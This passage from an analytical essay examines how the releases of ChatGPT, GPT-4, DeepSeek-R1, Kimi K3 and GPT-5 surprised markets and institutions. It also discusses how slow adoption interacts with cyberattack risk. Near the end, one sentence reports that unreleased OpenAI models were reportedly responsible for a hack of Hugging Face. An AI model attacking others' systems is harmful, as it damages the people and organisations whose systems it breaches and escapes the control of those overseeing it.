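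Secrecy may have indirectly made the November shock worse. OpenAI's staff already had GPT-4, which was still secret, so they underrated ChatGPT and launched it without preparing for a large public response. ITIF notes that ChatGPT's servers were often overloaded in the following months.

Few people outside OpenAI, by contrast, could use GPT-4 between August 2022 and February 2023. The Bing preview then softened the surprise by giving those who joined about five weeks with an early version before Microsoft confirmed that it was GPT-4. Nobody seems to have measured the surprise over GPT-4 separately, but share prices suggest a rough limit on its size. In the first version of their paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that the most exposed companies had gained over 9% on the least exposed by 31 March, including almost 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. GPT-4 therefore can't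 account for much more than 4%, unless other news was holding these shares back, and most of the later gains may have had other causes.

GPT-4 could have had a larger effect on the researchers' forecasts than ChatGPT. They were the most likely to have known about GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT made it famous, so they should have learned less from ChatGPT than everyone else did. With GPT-4, they saw abilities that most of them could not have tested before February 2023.

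## Why DeepSeek-R1 shocked markets a week after its release

The shock over DeepSeek-R1 is harder to blame on secrecy than the one over ChatGPT. DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, along with a paper on how it was trained. A month earlier, DeepSeek had published the model R1 was built on and reported its training cost. Yet the big reaction came only on 27 January, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. *What is China's DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025) describes this as a stock market record.

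### What DeepSeek had already published

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. On 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 on its website, announced that it matched o1-preview on two sets of maths problems, and promised to publish a model openly soon.

Some specialists noticed at once. That day, somebody on LessWrong posted *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*. The writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind the frontier, and added, "now I don't know what to think".

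In late December DeepSeek published V3, a conventional language model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave its training cost as $5.576 million and mentioned the R1 models by name. The trade press noticed the low cost. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek had used 2,048 chips for 57 days, whereas the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought a model this sophisticated typically needed 16,000 to 100,000 chips.

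| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of R1 on its website |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 and its training cost |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| 25 January 2025 | Downloads of DeepSeek's app reach 1.6 million |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |

By New Year, anyone could have known that DeepSeek had a reasoning model about as good as o1-preview at maths and a cheap, strong model to build on, and that it planned to give its work away.

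### What R1 added

In January DeepSeek (2025) announced that the finished R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, reports that R1 solved 79.8% of problems from a 2024 American maths competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, but that o1 did better on a programming test.

The paper also gave a recipe, which OpenAI had not done for o1. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by trial and error. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a simple program gave each answer a reward *r* for reaching the right result in the right format. DeepSeek then scored each answer relative to the group:

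score = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. If only one answer were right, it would score +3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect.

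DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of how to reason, but its score on the maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer as it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training for R1.

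The recipe needs a good model to start from. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) mentions researchers who tried similar methods two years earlier with much worse results, presumably because their base models were weaker. V3 was therefore a strong clue that R1 was coming.

R1 was also very cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page lists a price of $60, about 27 times as much. Part of OpenAI's price may have been profit, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more o1 cost to run. DeepSeek had less room for profit, because anybody could download R1, rent chips and undercut it. The price gap was smaller for conventional models. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $10 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet $15, and unlike R1, neither generated thousands of reasoning tokens before answering.

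### What the $5.576 million left out

DeepSeek arrived at its famous figure by multiplying the hours its chips had worked by an assumed rent:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The calculation covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek said explicitly that it excludes earlier research and experiments. R1's reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage, adds little to the total, because the computing for it cost about $294,000, according to a later peer-reviewed account.

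The full cost was certainly much higher. Heise's *DeepSeek* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tried to estimate it more realistically. On the day of the crash, Kahn's *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025) reported a claim by Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, that DeepSeek secretly had access to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Dario Amodei thought the reports described a mixture of H100s and two less capable types, worth about $1 billion in total. If that is right, DeepSeek's total spending wasn't vastly different from that of American laboratories.

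Many people compared the $6 million cost of one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on research as a whole. DeepSeek had not made this comparison. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* at first warned that "the cited numbers are not yet true", then added a correction clarifying that it meant the public's reading of them.

The figure is plausible for a single training run. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts, which cuts the arithmetic to roughly an eighteenth of what using them all would take. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the published details and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This doesn't rule out that DeepSeek misreported the details, since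 outsiders can verify the size of V3 but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Still, the low cost didn't require a breakthrough. Mercer and colleagues point out that Google had used mixture of experts in 2020 and that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024.

### Was V3 cheaper than anyone should have expected?

Within days of the crash, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that V3 was "on-trend at best". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came up to a year after the American models that people compared it with, so a model of equal quality should have cost a third to a quarter as much. But V3 was somewhat worse, by perhaps a factor of two in spending. Taking the higher figure:

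expected saving = 4 × 2 = 8 times

V3's $5.6 million would then be on trend if the American models had cost about $45 million. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", which is about $45 million or less.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess. Amodei's team had published a figure of 1.68 times a year in 2020, though he explained that it left out some kinds of progress and that the pace had probably increased since. At that rate, the expected saving is only 3.4 times, and V3 would have been ahead of the trend if the American models had cost more than $19 million. Amodei also had reasons to play down DeepSeek, because he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend restrictions on selling chips to China.

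The result also depends on which model V3 is compared with. Stanford's AI Index estimated that GPT-4 cost $79 million to train. OpenAI had finished training it over two years before V3 came out, so if costs fell fourfold each year, an equivalent model would have cost about $3.5 million by then. V3 cost more than that but was a better model, so this comparison supports Amodei. But the gap between V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 is too large for his rate to explain. The index estimated that the largest version of Llama 3.1 cost $170 million, 30 times as much as V3, and Meta had released it only five months earlier. At Amodei's rate, costs should have fallen by less than half in that time.

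An investor who compared V3 with Meta's models would therefore have found it astonishing, while someone at Anthropic, who had private information about costs, could see it as a normal step. Amodei declined to give Sonnet's exact training cost even in an essay meant to calm people down.

### Why the reaction took a week

Specialists noticed R1 before the wider public did. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, studied 17 communities on the social network Bluesky, six concerned with AI and the rest with academic disciplines. They searched users' posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 for mentions of DeepSeek. Shortly after 20 January, mentions rose slightly among AI researchers, people with a general interest in AI, computer scientists and engineers. In most other groups, they stayed largely flat until 27 January.

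Huynh and colleagues also estimated how much faster users who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek began posting about it on 27 January than in quiet periods. The rate rose 19-fold among AI researchers, 78-fold among computer scientists and 342-fold among economists. The increase was probably smallest among AI researchers because DeepSeek was already familiar to them.

In nearly all the groups with enough data, activity peaked around midday on 28 January. Because Huynh and colleagues count users as active for 24 hours after each post, this fits a burst of posting during and just after the crash on 27 January. Many people probably first heard of R1 because share prices had fallen. The sample leans towards prominent accounts, and Bluesky's users don't represent investors, so the study can't establish when fund managers found out. But it shows that the news circulated among people close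 to AI for a week before it spread further.

DeepSeek's app became popular during that week. Rai and Purnell report that by 25 January people had downloaded it 1.6 million times and it ranked first among iPhone apps in six countries, including the United States. Amodei suspected that R1 got so much attention partly because users could read its reasoning, which o1 hid. That can't be the whole explanation, since the November preview had also shown its reasoning.

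Other Chinese companies announced similar results at about the same time. Mercer and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released on the same day as R1 and that reportedly scored 77.5% on the maths competition. Two days later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a model that reportedly beat GPT-4o at a fiftieth of the price. Neither became nearly as famous, so capability and a low price were evidently not enough to get the world's attention. R1 also had a hit app, freely available weights and a memorable number attached to it, and investors may have reacted partly because they saw everyone else paying attention.

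### What investors sold

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) compared how share prices moved after R1 and after Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot. Taboga measured the change from the closing price on the first day of each period to the closing price on the last. This covers two days of trading for K3 and one for R1, whose period ran from Friday 24 January to Monday 27 January.

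| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| US semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not try to separate the effect of the models from other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga warns that the models' effects could even have been larger than the falls, because unrelated good news could have offset part of them.

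In January 2025, investors sold shares of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and bought shares of Meta, which spends tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. This would make sense if they had concluded that AI would need less computing than they had thought, since Nvidia would then sell less and Meta could spend less. But Microsoft and Alphabet also buy many chips and their shares fell, so this explanation doesn't fit every company.

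If DeepSeek-R1 had surprised investors only by being so capable, the shares of companies exposed to AI should have risen. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their share prices follow growth in the use of AI. Around new releases from the leading developers, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after standard adjustments. Their measure picks out many businesses that have nothing to do with chips, so it isn't a direct comparison with Nvidia, but it suggests that Nvidia's 17% fall was a response to something other than progress in AI.

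Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Kahn set out the case against the sell-off the afternoon it happened. Cheaper AI might increase demand for chips because companies would find many more uses for it. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that using a resource more efficiently tended to raise total consumption. Reasoning models also need more computing power to answer each question. The head of Microsoft and a former head of Intel made similar arguments that day.

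### What happened to the demand for chips

Whether cheaper AI reduces spending on chips depends on how much more of it people use. If the computing needed for each task falls by a factor of *k* and people carry out *m* times as many tasks, then total demand for computing changes by

m ÷ k

If each AI task needs a tenth of the computing power, total demand for computing power halves if people run five times as many tasks and doubles if they run twenty times as many.

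In practice it grew enormously. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months of 2026. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, handled about 0.5 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out, 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Over those 18 months, the share of closed models from the four leading American developers on OpenRouter fell from 64% to 23%, but their total use there grew almost fortyfold.

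Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's AI traffic, and its customers are unusually sophisticated. The figures also don't prove that R1 caused the growth. Over the same period, models became more capable and people began using them as agents, which consume far more tokens than chatbots. The Jevons paradox may have contributed, but demand could have risen this much without it.

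Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected chip sales to fall were wrong. Those who worried only that sales would grow more slowly than they had hoped are harder to judge, because we would have to compare later revenue with what they expected before R1. But an 86% rise in revenue in a year suggests that this worry was misplaced too.

### Had investors learned anything by the time of Kimi K3?

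On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, another Chinese model close to the frontier, and said it would publish the weights. K3 came third on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Markets reacted almost immediately, whereas they had taken a week to react to DeepSeek-R1.

The speed of the response suggests that investors had learned to watch Chinese releases. But they may have reacted quickly only because K3 was easier to interpret than R1, since they didn't have to decide whether a startling cost claim was true.

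Nvidia's fall was about a quarter as large as in January 2025, but this doesn't show that investors had absorbed the lesson about chip demand, because K3's price advantage was much smaller than R1's. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running all of Artificial Analysis's tests cost only 29% less than with Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the leading models in Taboga's comparison. Investors therefore had little reason to revise their estimates of how much computing AI would need, and Nvidia might have fallen only slightly even if they had learned nothing. A fairer test would be another model that matched the frontier at a small fraction of the price.

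The heaviest losses were among Moonshot's Chinese rivals. Before K3, Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only open model that accepted both images and video. Zhipu's shares fell 35.1% and MiniMax's fell 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open models, but they have large businesses besides AI and lost less than 2%. Taboga concludes that investors learned from K3 about a new competitor at an existing price, which mattered most to companies with little to sell except a similar model.

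The American companies seem to have suffered less. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic fell 1.8% and those tied to OpenAI fell 5.0%, but both trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly in small volumes, and may not be very reliable. Within days, Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers. At about the same time, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3. Some commentators suspected that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, which would let them shrink F − H on demand. Taboga found no public evidence confirming this.

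### A surprise about cost

R1 changed beliefs about how much good AI costs, who can build it, and what it can do. The change in beliefs about cost probably hurt share prices most, and it explains why investors sold chip stocks and bought Meta. The market's reaction to K3 supports this explanation. K3 was also Chinese and close to the frontier, but it did not bring a dramatic saving, and Nvidia fell much less. The comparison is imperfect because a strong Chinese model was no longer a novelty by July 2026.

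People were also surprised that a Chinese company could build such a cheap model. In Amodei's view, V3 was new because a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. He considered this important for geopolitics, though he thought the economics were ordinary. This surprise is hard to separate from the one about cost, because many people had assumed that American limits on chip exports would keep Chinese companies behind. It is unclear whether a cheap model from California would have worried Nvidia's shareholders as much.

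For investors, capability was the least important part of the surprise. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI already sold, so F and H barely changed, while O, the ability of the best open-weight model, jumped. But R1 probably also taught much of the public something about capability. Millions of people who had never paid for o1 could now watch a machine reason through a problem, much as ChatGPT had introduced them to abilities that were already on sale. That part of the surprise came from H − P.

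Most of the market shock therefore falls outside capability overhang, which concerns what AI can do rather than what it costs. The American companies' secrecy did play a part, though. They kept their training costs private, so investors had little to compare V3 with except outside estimates and Meta's expensive models. Publishing a few training costs might have corrected this, but releasing more models wouldn't have.

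DeepSeek had done roughly what supporters of gradual release recommend. It offered a preview in November, then released the base model, V3, in December and R1 in January, with technical papers for both. People who followed AI could anticipate R1, and Amodei says Anthropic certainly noticed V3. Investors had the same information for a month but made little use of it until DeepSeek's app reached the top of the charts.

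## Whether sudden discoveries overwhelm institutions or prompt them to act

An institution is overwhelmed by a new AI model if it has to reverse its decisions within months, suffers lasting damage, or never responds. Reversals are the easiest of these to find, but a reversal doesn't always mean the institution was overwhelmed. A regulator may ban a product and then lift the ban because it got the changes it wanted, in which case the ban worked.

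### What governments did about ChatGPT

New York City's public schools, the largest school system in the United States, restricted ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after its launch. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023) reports that the city cited safety and accuracy concerns for the ban, which it lifted on 18 May. The schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023) that the "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how ChatGPT could help students and teachers. According to Banks, the ban was never complete. The city had put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube and Netflix, and schools could request access. Banks had an obvious reason to play down the ban, but it probably did little harm in four and a half months because students could still use ChatGPT at home.

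Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, after a report that a data breach had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published in April, set out the conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had until the end of the month to meet most of them. It also had to keep out children under 13 and run a campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online about its use of personal data for training.

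ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then OpenAI let people keep their data out of AI training, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) describes. A European task force was still examining the company. Italy reversed its decision even faster than New York, but it got this opt-out in return. It could move quickly because it used an existing privacy law and didn't have to decide what to do about AI in general.

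The European Union took much longer. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended on what people used an AI system for, which poorly suited a chatbot with many uses. National governments were already working on this problem before ChatGPT, and on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, they adopted a version that covered general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added tougher duties for developers in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT therefore changed a law already in progress, and probably made its rules for general-purpose AI much stronger. Because those rules apply to the model rather than to a particular use, they also cover reasoning models, which no company was selling when ChatGPT launched.

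Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The declaration was not binding, but Britain also set up a permanent institute to test AI models. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still had the staff and skills to test Claude Mythos in 2026.

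*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) calls China an often overlooked first mover in regulating generative AI. Its rules, which took effect in August 2023, set strict requirements for training data. Officials narrowed them beforehand to exclude systems the public can't use, such as those inside hospitals or factories.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek published R1. *Regulating AI* (2026) recounts how the Trump administration dismantled Biden's policies and proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress rejected. That left the United States without a coherent national framework.

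### What governments did about DeepSeek-R1

The Garante was even quicker this time. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, and it blocked the app two days later, after the company replied that European law didn't apply to it. On 31 January Taiwan told its government agencies not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned it from state devices. Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February. South Korea's privacy regulator stopped new downloads in mid-February and allowed them again in late April.

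These measures targeted a Chinese company's app and what it might do with people's data. They had little to do with R1's abilities or low cost. Anyone could still run the downloadable model on their own computers or use a copy hosted by an American company. The bans on government devices have lasted longer than New York's school ban, probably because civil servants who can't use DeepSeek have plenty of other chatbots.

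R1 also changed the debate over chip exports. Critics cited it to argue that American export controls had failed to hold China back, while supporters, including Dario Amodei, cited it to argue that the controls mattered more than ever. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in December Trump agreed to sales of a much stronger chip. Trade negotiations with China seem to have influenced these reversals more than anything officials learned about R1.

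The change in attitudes to open models lasted longer. On 31 January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. The White House endorsed them in its AI Action Plan that July, and OpenAI published the weights of two models in August.

| Response | Started | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New York City restricts ChatGPT in schools | January 2023 | The city lifted the ban in May 2023 |
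| Italy blocks ChatGPT | 31 March 2023 | The block ended after four weeks, but OpenAI's privacy changes outlasted it |
| China regulates public generative AI | August 2023 | Lasted |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Trump revoked it after 15 months |
| Britain creates an institute to test AI | November 2023 | Lasted, under a new name |
| EU agrees rules for general-purpose models | December 2023 | Lasted, and applied from August 2025 |
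| Italy blocks DeepSeek's app | 30 January 2025 | Outlasted the ChatGPT block |
| Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices | 4 February 2025 | Lasted |
| South Korea stops new DeepSeek downloads | February 2025 | Downloads resumed in April 2025 |
| US requires licences for H20 chips | April 2025 | The government changed course in July 2025 |

Several institutions reversed themselves within months, but none of these reversals seems to have done lasting damage. The responses that took most of a year survived better than the quick ones, apart from Biden's order, which was revoked because of an election. The US Congress came closest to not responding at all, as it failed to agree on national rules. Surprise doesn't explain that failure well, because Congress had more than three years to recover from ChatGPT.

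### Are shocks useful?

Political scientists call a sudden event that forces an issue onto the political agenda a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon introduced in 1984. In Kingdon's theory, governments change policy when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together. These opportunities are short, and a crisis can create one by drawing wide attention to the problem. On this view, steady progress in AI might be more dangerous than sudden progress, because no single event would force politicians to pay attention.

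Thomas Birkland later made the definition more precise. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. The 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska, for example, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

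ChatGPT fits this definition fairly well, with teachers as one of the communities affected. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event because it let the general public experience AI directly. The study also credits coordinated announcements by OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the company's staff expecting so few users. Earlier progress in AI had drawn little political attention to its dangers. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* analysed 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents contained very little about events or statistics that highlighted social and ethical concerns.

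But the EU proposed its AI Act during those quiet years. That law is the best evidence for Kingdon's theory, because a solution was already available when ChatGPT drew attention to the problem. The United States had no comparable bill close to passing, so Biden used an executive order, which the next president could cancel with a signature. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but don't guarantee policy change. For instance, school shootings in the United States regularly dominate the news without changing the law.

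DeLeo and colleagues give two further reasons not to rely on shocks. Research suggests that these opportunities tend to come from accumulated experience of a problem rather than from single events. And a new law doesn't prove that anybody has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes. A sudden event also makes it easier for officials to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. That would have been a poor excuse with ChatGPT, because very similar models had been on sale for months.

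A shock can also help the wrong people or lead to the wrong policy. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) argues that the rise of generative AI was a focusing event that gave large technology companies more power over policy. One plausible reason is that officials who suddenly need to understand a technology will ask the people who make it.

In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957 is a famous example of a useful shock. Within a year Congress had passed a law to spend heavily on education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. But the United States responded to Sputnik by racing the Soviet Union, and many Americans drew the same lesson from R1. People who want governments to take AI more seriously may therefore welcome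 such a shock, but those who want governments to slow AI down should be much less keen.

### Do people react more to sudden change than to gradual change?

No study seems to have compared how institutions respond to the same AI progress when it arrives suddenly and when it arrives gradually. The nearest evidence is about climate change. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) found in several experiments that people took a warming trend more seriously when they saw it as a series of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a lake froze each winter, than when they saw gradually rising temperatures. If this effect carries over to AI, a list of jobs that models can and can't do might alarm people more than a rising benchmark score.

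In *Tipping points ahead?* (2022), Formanski, Pein and colleagues expected something similar but didn't find it. They recruited 398 people online and divided them into four groups. One group read that temperatures would rise steadily and saw a straight-line graph. Another read that the climate would change abruptly after passing certain thresholds and saw a graph that curved upwards. The third read only general facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

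People who read about thresholds thought abrupt changes were more likely, but they didn't see climate change as more catastrophic, less controllable or more of a risk than people who read about a steady rise. Both groups were willing to donate more to environmental organisations than people who had read nothing. Telling people about climate change apparently made more difference to donations than describing it as sudden.

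The two studies don't really contradict each other, because one changed how people saw past data and the other changed a prediction. It may be easier to shock people with something that has already happened. But neither tested a real shock, and both measured individual opinions. Two ministers with the same opinion about the risk are under very different pressure if one has read about a trend and the other has journalists outside the office.

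### The disappointment over GPT-5

A release that looks weak can make people think AI progress has stalled. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after two years of speculation, and many people were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading models were performing at similar levels and none was pulling ahead.

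The measurements showed no sign of a slowdown, though the margin of error was wide. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. That is an increase of about 50%. At that rate the horizon would double roughly every six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend of doubling every seven months.

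GPT-5 probably seemed modest because people compared it with o3. They would have noticed a much bigger change if OpenAI had released nothing since GPT-4. Iterative deployment worked in the sense that OpenAI got from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without the shock Altman had wanted to avoid. But some people mistook the lack of a shock for a lack of progress. In the equation, H rose while P fell, at least for them.

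This kind of mistake matters because small improvements can add up to a large practical change. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes it 90% of the time. Someone who tried both agents on single steps would hardly notice the difference.

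Some users also learned more from the release than the reaction to it suggests. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after they first appeared. GPT-5 increased their use by selecting automatically when to reason. According to Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day rose within days from less than 1% to 7%. Millions of people were therefore trying a stronger kind of model than they had used before, while commentators were lowering their opinion of AI.

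The complacency that GPT-5's launch supposedly caused had no obvious lasting effect on policy. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's order and backed a ban on state AI laws months before the launch, so disappointment with GPT-5 can't explain its approach. Within five months of the launch, two states enacted rules for the most advanced models. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act in December. GPT-5 may have weakened support for stronger rules, but these two laws suggest that the effect was small or brief.

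### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Narayanan and Kapoor thought it strange that GPT-5 had made people more sympathetic to their views, since they don't argue that AI will stop improving. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that society has time to adapt even if AI improves very quickly, because its benefits and harms arrive only when people use it.

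They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations then change how they work. Every stage takes time, and a better model speeds up only some of them. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity still barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners had gained little by replacing steam with electric power. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

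Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous move especially slowly, often with good reason. The software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the problem first.

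Even popular tools may change less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, but the distinction between trying a tool and depending on it still matters.

If they are right, a capability overhang is less worrying than it sounds. A bank could badly underestimate the best AI systems and still have years to correct its mistake before competitors reorganised around those systems.

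Scott Alexander disagrees about the pace. His reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make most claims about its limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles are outside the AI system, so a better design can't remove them. A drug trial, for example, takes time however clever the chemist is.

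Students in New York's schools began using ChatGPT within weeks of its release, without the schools choosing to adopt it, and the schools had to deal with the resulting homework. Slow adoption protects an institution from its own mistakes and from competitors that are equally slow, but it doesn't help much when the institution has to respond to individuals, who can start using a free chatbot the same evening they hear of it.

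### Effects that don't wait for adoption

Share prices can move before anyone adopts a new technology, because they depend on what investors expect. Nvidia's shares fell 17% a week after DeepSeek released R1. Few companies can have reorganised around the model by then, so a change in investors' expectations was enough to move the price.

But financial markets have prepared for sudden falls. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators introduced new limits on trading afterwards. American exchanges also pause all share trading if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. It fell only 1.5% on the day of the DeepSeek crash, so trading continued. Many investors lost money, but the market kept working and Nvidia's business went on growing. The market coped because regulators and exchanges had learned from earlier crashes and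 had rules ready, not because adoption was slow.

Attacks on software are a harder test because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to slowly adopt a technology. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of dangers such as hacking. They say their argument about misuse was always separate from the one about adoption, and depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

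Slow adoption makes the threat of cyberattacks worse, even though it delays any job losses and gives people longer to prepare for them. Attackers can act as soon as they get a good enough model, while hospitals are as slow as ever to install patches and train staff.

Suppose that everyone learns of a new capability in month 0 and that preparing takes 12 months in both cases. The numbers are only illustrative:

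| Threat | Time needed to prepare | Threat arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers reorganise and cut jobs | 12 months | Month 36 | Two years to spare |
| Attackers use the model to break into hospitals | 12 months | Month 6 | Six months too late |

The backlog of unpatched flaws that Claude found in open-source software is a real example of this delay.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders have survived something like this before. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders used these tools too, often better than attackers did, because they had fuller access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years, teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids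 to be at real risk this time.

Some harm doesn't require a release. Unreleased OpenAI models were reportedly responsible for the hack of Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that risks arise when AI "is deployed, not when it is developed", and they could reasonably call a company's internal use deployment. But slow public adoption can't protect against a model that the public has never had.

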